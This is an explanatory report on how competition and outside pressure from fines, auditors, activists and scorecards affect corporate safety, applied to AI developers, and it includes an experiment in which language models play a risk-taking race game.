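Exploratory findings deserve less weight than confirmed predictions, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. In the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the rival's last choice multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by only 1.3. Neither that effect nor the effect of race position was quite significant. The tendency to follow a rival is still more believable than the effect of falling behind, because people in many earlier experiments with repeated games also copied each other's last move.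 The effect of falling behind needs a new experiment designed to test it.

The experiment did not vary the level of competition. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so the results cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. People developing the technology alone might have played Unsafe just as often for the extra points. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation but still recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their data cannot support that recommendation without a comparison group that faced less pressure.

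### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han, had seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Several were small, cheap versions. The team also fitted a statistical model to each AI's choices to see which information best predicted its next move. The table shows how often each AI played Unsafe in the first five rounds.

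| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

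GPT-5.4-nano's average rate of Unsafe play was within two percentage points of the human average, but it did not react to its rival as people did. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar races, people's races appeared in all eleven groups, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average of 33% is misleading.

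Instructions changed the models' behaviour more than anything else in the study. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the model on a six-step scale from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the cautious end to the bold end raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such a system to make decisions could therefore make it cautious or reckless with a one-sentence instruction.

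It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but the test does not show whether they did.

Only two small OpenAI models were tested in games with more than two players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased.

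These figures don't show whether having more players makes a race more dangerous, because the payments changed along with the number of players. When everyone played Safe, each player gained a third of a point per round in a group of three, broke even in a group of four, and lost a fifth of a point in a group of five. Pham and colleagues also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and they ran no matching two-player games for comparison.

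The larger games also show why a player's position is hard to interpret. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. When the executive was described as bold, the order reversed, and the model played Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Unsafe play moves a company forward faster, so the boldest players tend to end up in the lead, and being in front may not have made the model bolder. The same problem affects the human data, where winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

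### From small prizes to company boards

Winning the race was worth £2, and an Unsafe choice added less than three pence to a player's pay for the round. A frontier developer's board may have billions of dollars at stake. Larger sums make both winning and avoiding a disaster matter more, so scaling up the results would not show how a board would behave.

The players also decided alone and anonymously, with two minutes for each choice and no way to talk to their rivals. Directors, unlike the players, take advice, answer to investors and can lose their jobs. Having lawyers and a reputation to protect would make directors more careful than the players were, but pressure from investors, who can replace a chief executive for moving too slowly, would make them less careful.

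Another difference is who gets hurt. An Unsafe choice in the race risked only the player's own winnings, so it measured willingness to gamble rather than to endanger strangers. The experiments with mice and leprosy patients included a victim but no race. People might be more or less careful with a stranger's safety than with their own £2.

The experiments are more useful for testing broad claims about human nature, such as the claim that competition reliably corrupts people. Most of the 45 designs did not support that claim. An argument that AI companies will cut corners therefore has to rest on their particular incentives, such as how much they gain by winning and who bears the losses from a failure. Studies of real industries where competition increased are a better guide to how strongly firms respond to such incentives.

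The tendency to follow a rival is the result most likely to carry over to companies, because it does not depend on large sums or on a particular kind of person. It works in both directions, since players were also more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. But the players saw every choice their rival made, whereas an AI company can see when a competitor releases a model but often not how long the competitor tested it. Companies may therefore find it easier to copy a competitor's haste than its caution.

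## Industries where competition changed

New firms tend to enter markets that are growing or badly served, and these markets may become safer or more dangerous for reasons unrelated to competition. To isolate the effect of competition, economists look for natural experiments, events that changed conditions for some firms but not others, and compare the two groups.

Suppose a government opens its northern ferry routes to new companies but keeps its southern routes closed. Over five years, accidents fall from 12 a year to 10 in the north and from 8 to 5 in the south. The southern drop may be due to better radar, which all ferries now have. If the north would have had the same drop of three without the new companies, competition added one accident a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy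 change. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand.

Studies of American nuclear plants and English hospitals use this method, and both found that competition did no harm or helped. Studies of vehicle testing, credit ratings and structural biology found that competition lowered quality. These three compare places, industries or projects that had more competition with others that had less, so their findings depend more on ruling out other explanations.

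### When the customer wants leniency

Most American states that require emissions tests leave the testing to private garages. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites for *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* and counted 27 states that license competing private firms and 11 that run their own test centres. A private garage has to please drivers who want their cars to pass even if the emissions are too high.

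In New York the state also fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot attract drivers with a discount. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer can cost a garage more than $2,000 a year in revenue from servicing and repairing the car.

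The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Adjusting for other differences between cars and areas, they found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase means garages passed roughly one in 80 cars that should have failed. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

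The best evidence that garages were cheating comes from a detail of the test rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that become ready again only after substantial driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unready, and newer cars with only one, which made newer cars harder to pass dishonestly. An additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If the increase had occurred because garages in areas with more competitors tested cleaner cars, the pass rate of newer cars should have risen too.

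New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few loyal customers, and 40% of them closed within a year. If the stricter ones were more likely to close, that would have added to the pressure on the survivors to be lenient.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those run by city governments and universities. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The estimates imply that their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each additional garage. Competition cannot explain this fall, so crowded areas may differ in some way that the analysis missed. The study's main weakness is that no outside event changed the number of garages, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot be certain competition caused the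 leniency.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company pays for the grade. Investors paid until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy to share ratings without paying. Investors want accurate ratings, but a company wants a high one because it can then borrow more cheaply.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

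In industries where Fitch gained more market share, rival agencies gave companies higher ratings. A typical increase in Fitch's share raised ratings by one step, such as from A− to A, for between one in nine and one in five companies. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

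Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once they expected those reputations to earn them less. An inflated rating pleases the client immediately, but investors may not discover the mistake for years, because many bonds are not due until ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them.

The main weakness of the finding is that Fitch chose where to expand. If it had chosen industries where defaults were hard to predict, the older agencies' ratings would have looked worse there anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested this by predicting defaults from company accounts, and these predictions were no worse where Fitch was strong. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the evidence and found that the original result was sensitive to how researchers allow for differences between industries,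 so it is less secure than its default figures suggest.

Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition had good effects on the judgement of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so their clients soon find out who was wrong.

### When failure costs the seller

From the late 1990s, several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the sold reactors, before and after their sale, with reactors that stayed under the old system, and found that safety improved. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is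 no worse*, an article for a wider audience, she concluded more cautiously that safety did not decline and may have improved.

The new owners had a financial reason to avoid faults. Under the old system, regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs, which softened the loss from a shutdown. In a competitive market, a reactor earns nothing while it is off. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down. Since faults often force reactors to shut down, careful maintenance could raise both safety and profits. The reactors also produced more electricity after they changed owners.

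The same incentive may be much weaker for the worst accidents, because a meltdown could cost other people far more than the plant's owner would pay. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion, while *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the liability cover that American law required of nuclear plants at about $660 million. No American reactor melted down in the years after the sales, so Hausman's results are about lesser problems. They show that competition did not make routine operation less safe, but they provide little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in several decades.

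The reactors also changed owners when they entered a new market, so better management may account for some of the improvement. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai repeated the analysis and raised several objections, which Hausman (2019) addressed in *Comment*. Hausman (2014) warned that some ageing plants might struggle to remain profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less to gain from maintaining it.

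English hospitals provide a clearer example of competition helping. In 2006 the government encouraged National Health Service hospitals to compete for patients but continued to set the price it paid for each treatment. Hospitals could therefore earn more by attracting patients, but they could not attract them by charging less. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. Death rates improved more where there were more rivals, and costs did not rise. The paper won a prize from the American Economic Association (2016).

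The main weakness is that hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, so anything else that improved city hospitals after 2006 could look like an effect of competition. Patients also rarely know a hospital's death rate. They may rely on their family doctors or the hospital's general reputation, both imperfect guides to the quality of care.

There is some evidence that competition can help more widely. A study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. The researchers suggest that governments could promote competition to reduce corporate misconduct. However, employers lose work time and often pay compensation when a worker is injured, so this finding may not extend to harm that a company inflicts on strangers.

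### Racing to publish first

Scientists compete for credit rather than customers, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the effect of this rivalry in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists deposit these structures in a public database that scores how well each one fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure a structure's quality separately from the protein's importance.

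In their model, the most important proteins attract the most teams. Each team knows that another may publish first but cannot see how far along the other is, so it stops refining its work earlier than it would if it were alone. The model therefore predicts that work on the most important proteins will be the lowest in quality.

Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what was known about the protein in advance. They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking with those near the bottom. The top proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the average structure in the top group was worse than roughly three-quarters of those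 in the bottom group.

The researchers adjusted for a protein's size and complexity, in case important proteins were harder to work on, but this made little difference to the results. They also examined publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins rather than to publish first. Quality fell less as importance rose among these groups, which suggests that racing caused much of the decline elsewhere. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who were told a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

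The evidence is weakest on timing. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the time saved fell to about six weeks, too little to distinguish from chance. The quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still substantial. So some of the original difference reflects which laboratories choose important proteins.

The reward for winning was also fairly modest, so scientists evidently cut corners even without a winner-take-all prize. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though it received less attention.

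Later teams repaired most of the damage by studying the same proteins again, but this cost more than it would have for the first team to take longer. Each new attempt cost about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on this repeat work since 1971.

### What separates the harmful cases from the others

| Industry | What the chooser rewards | Can the chooser see quality? | Who bears the harm? | Price | Effect of competition |
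|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tests | A pass | The driver sees the result, but the state may not see the cheating | People who breathe the air | Set by the state | More leniency |
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Investors learn slowly how accurate it was | Mostly investors | Set by the agencies | Higher, less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| Protein research | Being first | Yes, through public scores | Later researchers and their funders | None | Faster, poorer work |
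| Nuclear power | Steady, cheap electricity | Shutdowns are obvious, but the risk of a meltdown is not | The owner for shutdowns, the public for a meltdown | Set by the market | Safety no worse, perhaps better |
| Hospitals | Good treatment | Partly | Mostly the patient | Set by the government | Fewer deaths |

The best explanation for these results is that competition increases the pressure on providers to do what their customers reward. Drivers and companies with debts reward leniency, while patients reward good treatment. But even patients can reward bad conduct when one person's gain is another's loss. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of liver transplants in which centres with more competitors exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list.

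Competition can help or harm when prices are fixed. Sellers who cannot compete on price compete harder on whatever else wins customers, which may be better care, as in England's hospitals, or dishonesty, as in New York's garages. Where sellers set their own prices, they may instead save money by cutting precautions that buyers cannot see.

Researchers racing to be first produced worse protein structures, even though anyone could look up a structure's quality score, because the reward for being first did not depend much on that score. A public safety score may therefore do little to improve safety in an industry whose customers care mainly about who is ahead.

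These five studies rule out the claim that competition always makes firms less careful, and they suggest what to look for in the market for AI. They cannot show precisely how much each of the conditions above matters, because the industries differ in many other ways and the ratings and nuclear results are disputed.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Businesses that buy AI models have good reasons to want reliable ones. A model that deletes files or leaks customers' data costs the buyer money, much as a shutdown costs the owner of a nuclear plant. But a business may also prefer a model that rarely stops to ask permission, because it finishes more work. When the risk falls on outsiders, that business is like a driver who wants to pass an emissions test even if the car pollutes too much.

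Consumers want useful answers, but they may also reward flattery and dislike refusals. A person who wants help with something dangerous will favour the most lenient model. Governments have stronger reasons to care about public safety because voters hold them responsible for accidents, but their armed forces and intelligence agencies may want fewer restrictions than a developer thinks wise.

Large companies, governments and consumers can all judge some aspects of an AI model's quality. A large company can test a model on its own work before signing a contract, and a government can employ specialists to look for dangerous abilities. Most consumers can only try the product and read reviews. All of these buyers can miss rare but serious faults, much as an inaccurate credit rating can go unnoticed for years.

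Askell and colleagues pointed out that when businesses or consumers are the buyers, much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on outsiders. A government buyer bears more of the harm within its own country, at least politically, but has less reason to consider harm abroad.

The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it first appears, because a reactor with a serious fault usually has to stop, and its owner immediately loses income, while an AI model with a serious hidden fault can go on earning money. Requiring developers to withdraw faulty models from the market until they are repaired would give AI companies an incentive closer to a reactor owner's, but only if someone found the faults.

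Governments mostly do not control AI prices. Developers selling to businesses can compete on price, which rewards them for spending less on precautions that customers do not notice. Many consumers use free versions, so developers must attract them in other ways, including by making their models agreeable. When buying AI, governments can write safety requirements into a contract before they compare bids, which individual consumers cannot do.

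Like the protein scientists, AI developers are racing to be first, and the prize may be much larger. Later work repaired most of the damage in structural biology. AI companies can likewise correct many faults after release, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or undo a catastrophe.

The studies of garages and rating agencies may apply most directly to the companies that test AI models. If developers choose and pay their own safety evaluators, an evaluator that finds too many problems may lose its next contract to a more lenient rival. Adding evaluators would then make the tests less trustworthy. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a speaker's complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because even investors dislike seeing the bonds they own downgraded. Businesses that rely on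 an AI model might be just as unhappy to see it fail a safety test. If a public body assigned the evaluators, or paid them itself, developers could no longer reward leniency.

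## How regulators, activists and customers change firms

Larch, the invented AI company, would have run its extra safety tests if skipping them had cost it another $10 million. The table gives an invented example of each way outsiders could make up that $10 million.

| Source of leverage | How it works | An example that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | A regulator punishes firms it catches | A one-in-four chance of a $40 million fine |
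| Permits | A regulator forbids a sale until the firm complies | Larch cannot release the model without the tests, whatever the contracts are worth |
| Liability | A court makes a firm pay the people it harms | Another $200 million in damages after a failure, which the tests make 5 percentage points less likely |
| Lost sales | Customers buy elsewhere | 100 customers who each take away $100,000 of business |
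| Reputation | Bad publicity makes investors and partners wary | A fall of 0.1% in the value of a $10 billion company |
| Hiring | Staff leave, or candidates turn down jobs | 20 engineers who each cost $500,000 to replace |
| Threat of a future law | Misconduct makes lawmakers more likely to act | A 10-point rise in the chance of a law that would cost Larch $100 million |

Real managers seldom know these figures. They have to guess how likely a fine or a boycott is, and one way to guess is to watch what happens to other firms.

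### One fine, many mills

Large American paper mills must report every month how much pollution they release into rivers. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) used reports from 217 mills to study what happened after a regulator fined one of them. Over the following year, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was, and the average fine was only $48,000.

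In a state with 20 mills, each with a 2% chance of a violation in any month, regulators would expect about 4.8 violations a year. After a fine, they would expect about 1.6.

Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that managers are unsure how strict their regulator is, and a fine on a neighbour gives them evidence. That evidence goes out of date, and by the second year the estimated effect had shrunk to less than half its first-year size and was no longer clearly different from zero. Formal warnings and orders without a financial penalty had no detectable effect even in the first year, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

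The study covers only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 regulators, so a few states account for the result. A regulator that starts fining mills may also become stricter in ways that the records do not capture, and mills would respond to that too. The mills also measured their own pollution and may have hidden more of it once they feared a fine. To test for this, Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did.

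### Changing who pays the auditor

Many regulators rely on private auditors to check firms, and the firms choose and pay those auditors. Studies of New York's garages and the credit rating agencies suggest that this rewards leniency. Neither study could change the arrangement to see what would happen, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

Heavily polluting factories there had to hire an auditor every year. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

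*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different system that the researchers tested with the state's pollution regulator. For about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

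Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

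Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that a change in incentives caused a change in conduct. The experiment can't establish which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying for a favourable report, and surprise checks would do little if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

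The trial also had a powerful regulator behind it. Gujarat's pollution board could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Without that threat, accurate reports might have changed little. The researchers could also pay for accuracy, because a second engineer could test the same chimney ten days later to check the first reading. Accuracy may be harder to check for AI models, since two honest evaluators may look for different faults and find different ones.

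### Promises without penalties

Public opinion turned against the American chemical industry in the 1980s, partly because of the gas leak at Bhopal. The share of people with a favourable view fell from 30% to 14% in ten years, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

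King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme against official toxic emissions records for 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

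The finding that members improved more slowly is the less certain of the two. It disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, although that test could use only the companies that joined or left after the programme began. None of their tests showed members improving faster.

The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it. If so, membership helped protect companies from criticism, and dirty companies had the most reason to join. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

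By then the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and some outside threat, either from campaigners or from a government that might intervene.

The American nuclear industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected its members and twice passed a damning assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with making reactors safer. The institute also had the advantage of dealing with fewer companies, which competed less with each other.

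### Campaigns aimed at companies

Activists who cannot get a law passed can put pressure on a company directly. The political economist David Baron calls this private politics. Baron and Diermeier, in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, contrast it with public politics, in which activists work through government. In their model, activists target companies that look likely to give way, and a company can try to build a reputation that sends them elsewhere. Baron (2012) distinguishes activists who threaten a company with a damaging campaign from those who offer it their expertise.

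Sarah Soule, a sociologist at Stanford, argues in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021) that campaigns do change companies. Part of her evidence comes from work with Brayden King of Northwestern University (not the King of the Responsible Care study). They studied 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported by the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. They estimated how each company's shares would normally have moved with the market, and treated any departure from that as investors' reaction to the protest.

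Over the 26 trading days around a protest, shares did about 1% worse than expected on average. But some of these protests coincided with other news, such as an earnings announcement or a lawsuit. Excluding those protests, the average shortfall was only 0.4%, which was borderline statistically significant.

Investors cared more about the subject of a protest than its size. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned workers and 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers, while the number of protesters made no clear difference. Longer newspaper reports were associated with larger falls. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage lost less, perhaps because investors learned little new from the protest.

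Boycotts have a similar effect. Brayden King studied 133 of them from 1990 to 2005, and according to the Kellogg School of Management, the target's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement. If the boycott continued, they fell by another 0.7% for each day of national news coverage. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes damage to a company's finances from damage to its image. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought a boycott more press coverage but did not affect the initial fall in the share price, which depended more on the company targeted.

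King estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. His earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because most never reach a national newspaper. Reporters may also prefer to cover boycotts that already look likely to succeed, which would make media attention seem to cause more concessions than it does.

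Customers put surprisingly little pressure on firms through what they buy. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* After comparing what people said with what they bought, he said consumers have "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will" (Kellogg Insight, *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*).

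Soule cites two exceptions: a 4.7% fall in sales after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and a boycott that cost Fruit of the Loom $50 million in 2009 after the clothing company closed a factory in Honduras. Still, a company that spends more on safety cannot count on its admirers to pay for it, and they may help the company more by complaining loudly about its competitors.

### How campaigns affect laws

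A company under pressure can often choose between changing voluntarily and waiting for a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this choice as a contest between a company, an activist group and a regulator, and finds that the result depends heavily on whether the regulator is active.

Suppose no regulator is likely to act, and a boycott costs Larch $2 million a month. Running the tests would leave Larch $10 million worse off, so it does better to give in at once if it expects the boycott to last more than five months. It might run the tests in advance to avoid a boycott. Here private politics helps the activists and hurts the company.

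Now suppose that lawmakers have a 50% chance of passing a strict law that would cost Larch $60 million. Larch could adopt a modest safety programme for $10 million, which would make the problem look less urgent and cut the chance of the law to 20%. The programme would reduce the law's expected cost to Larch by $18 million, which is $8 million more than the programme costs. In this case private politics helps the company and hurts the activists, who get a modest programme but probably lose a strict law.

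In Egorov and Harstad's model, an active regulator changes why activists boycott. They start and prolong boycotts to make a law more likely, rather than to win a promise from the company. The model fits the broad pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, but this is weak evidence because the two places differ in many other ways.

Better evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which reports experiments on American voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest environmental programmes, all three groups became less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

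That is awkward for anyone who wants voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires. An industry-wide promise is the most useful kind, because no company loses ground to a rival by keeping it, but it is also the most likely to head off a law. Getting a promise instead of a law need not be a bad trade. Egorov and Harstad point out that self-regulation saves administrative costs, though it also causes delay. It becomes a bad trade if the companies break the promise, as Responsible Care's critics feared.

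Campaigns can also do more harm than good. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) models campaigns that work by damaging a company's reputation. In this model, society gains most clearly when the company cares a great deal about its reputation, the harm it causes is serious, and the activists are not too passionate.

### Do companies give in only when it is cheap?

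Sceptics say outside pressure makes companies give up only what they would hardly miss, and some of the evidence supports them. The average paper mill released only about 35% of the pollution its permit allowed, so many mills may have needed little more than careful maintenance to avoid a violation. A $48,000 fine might not change the behaviour of a mill that needed a new treatment plant.

Companies can also respond with publicity, which is easier than conceding. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes that the group considered indecent. After two months the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television. McDonnell and King studied this kind of response across 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies publicised more of their good works, which diluted the criticism without answering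 it.

Even real concessions vary a good deal. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and it also announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing the advertisement cost little, but the spending was a larger commitment. A count of successful boycotts does not distinguish a company that only withdrew an advertisement from one that did both. Soule therefore separates concrete concessions from symbolic ones.

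Yet some companies have made large concessions after protests. In 1960, Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's and refused to leave. The manager estimated that the protests cost about $200,000 and said that profits had halved that year. Woolworth's then agreed to serve Black customers. On Long Island, protesters spent years opposing a nuclear power plant at Shoreham. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they shifted the debate from the need for electricity to whether people nearby would be safe in an emergency. Costs rose, and the company eventually abandoned the plant.

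In both cases the pressure was also expensive for the companies. The Greensboro protesters drove away customers day after day, and the Shoreham plant needed a licence to operate. The factories in Gujarat that cut their pollution most were the ones that faced closure. Companies do compare costs, as the sceptics say, but outsiders can win large changes when they threaten a large loss and can keep up the threat.

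Whether outside pressure could change a frontier developer depends partly on how the loss it causes grows with the company. A fixed fine soon becomes trivial as a company grows. A 1% fall in the share price costs the owners of a $300 billion company $3 billion, which would matter even beside very large contracts. But the company itself does not pay that money, the shares may recover, and an unlisted developer has no daily share price to fall.

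### When companies influence the regulator

Much of the best evidence that outside pressure changes firms comes from cases where a regulator was willing to punish them, and companies have a strong incentive to weaken that willingness. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen through political donations or the prospect of a well-paid industry job, or simply because the industry supplies most of the regulator's information.

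The paper mills broke their limits 423 times in nine years and received 24 fines. Regulatory capture could explain why there were so few fines, but so could a small budget or a run of minor violations, and the records don't show which was responsible. Whatever the reason, one can conclude only that fines changed the mills' behaviour when regulators used them, which most regulators in the study never did.

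The Gujarat audits show how hard it can be to tell capture from other failures. The state's High Court, rather than the regulator, set up the system in 1996 because inspections were not working. Officials later paid little attention to the audit reports, which they believed to be false, and the industry then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody acted on them. A captured regulator might have behaved the same way, but this one penalised factories quite often when it had evidence it trusted, and better information was enough to make it more effective.

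Companies can also influence the information officials receive. American federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before the rule becomes final. A company can submit its own comment or give money to a charity or community group that then submits one supporting the company's position. Officials who read the group's comment may not know that the company funds the group.

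Activist campaigns can weaken some of companies' political influence. *Blacklisted Benefactors* found that after a boycott, companies gave significantly less to politicians' election campaigns, and politicians returned a larger share of those donations. But a company whose donations embarrass politicians can still lobby in private, so the drop in donations may overstate how much influence it has lost.

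*Activists versus Captured Regulators* makes a theoretical case for protest where regulatory capture is a problem. The activists in its model know less than the regulator and their protests are wasteful, but society may still gain because a regulator that favours the industry has to worry about provoking a protest. The argument assumes that money does not sway activists, so it would not hold for groups that depend on the industry's donations.

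## Scorecards, surveys and testimony about AI developers

Customers, campaigners and regulators can reward a careful AI company only if they can tell it from a careless one. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have graded the companies to make this easier. Repeated grades can also show whether conduct worsened as competition became closer, although most grades depend on what companies choose to publish.

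### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies that develop foundation models, large AI models that can be the basis for many products. It used 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

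The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

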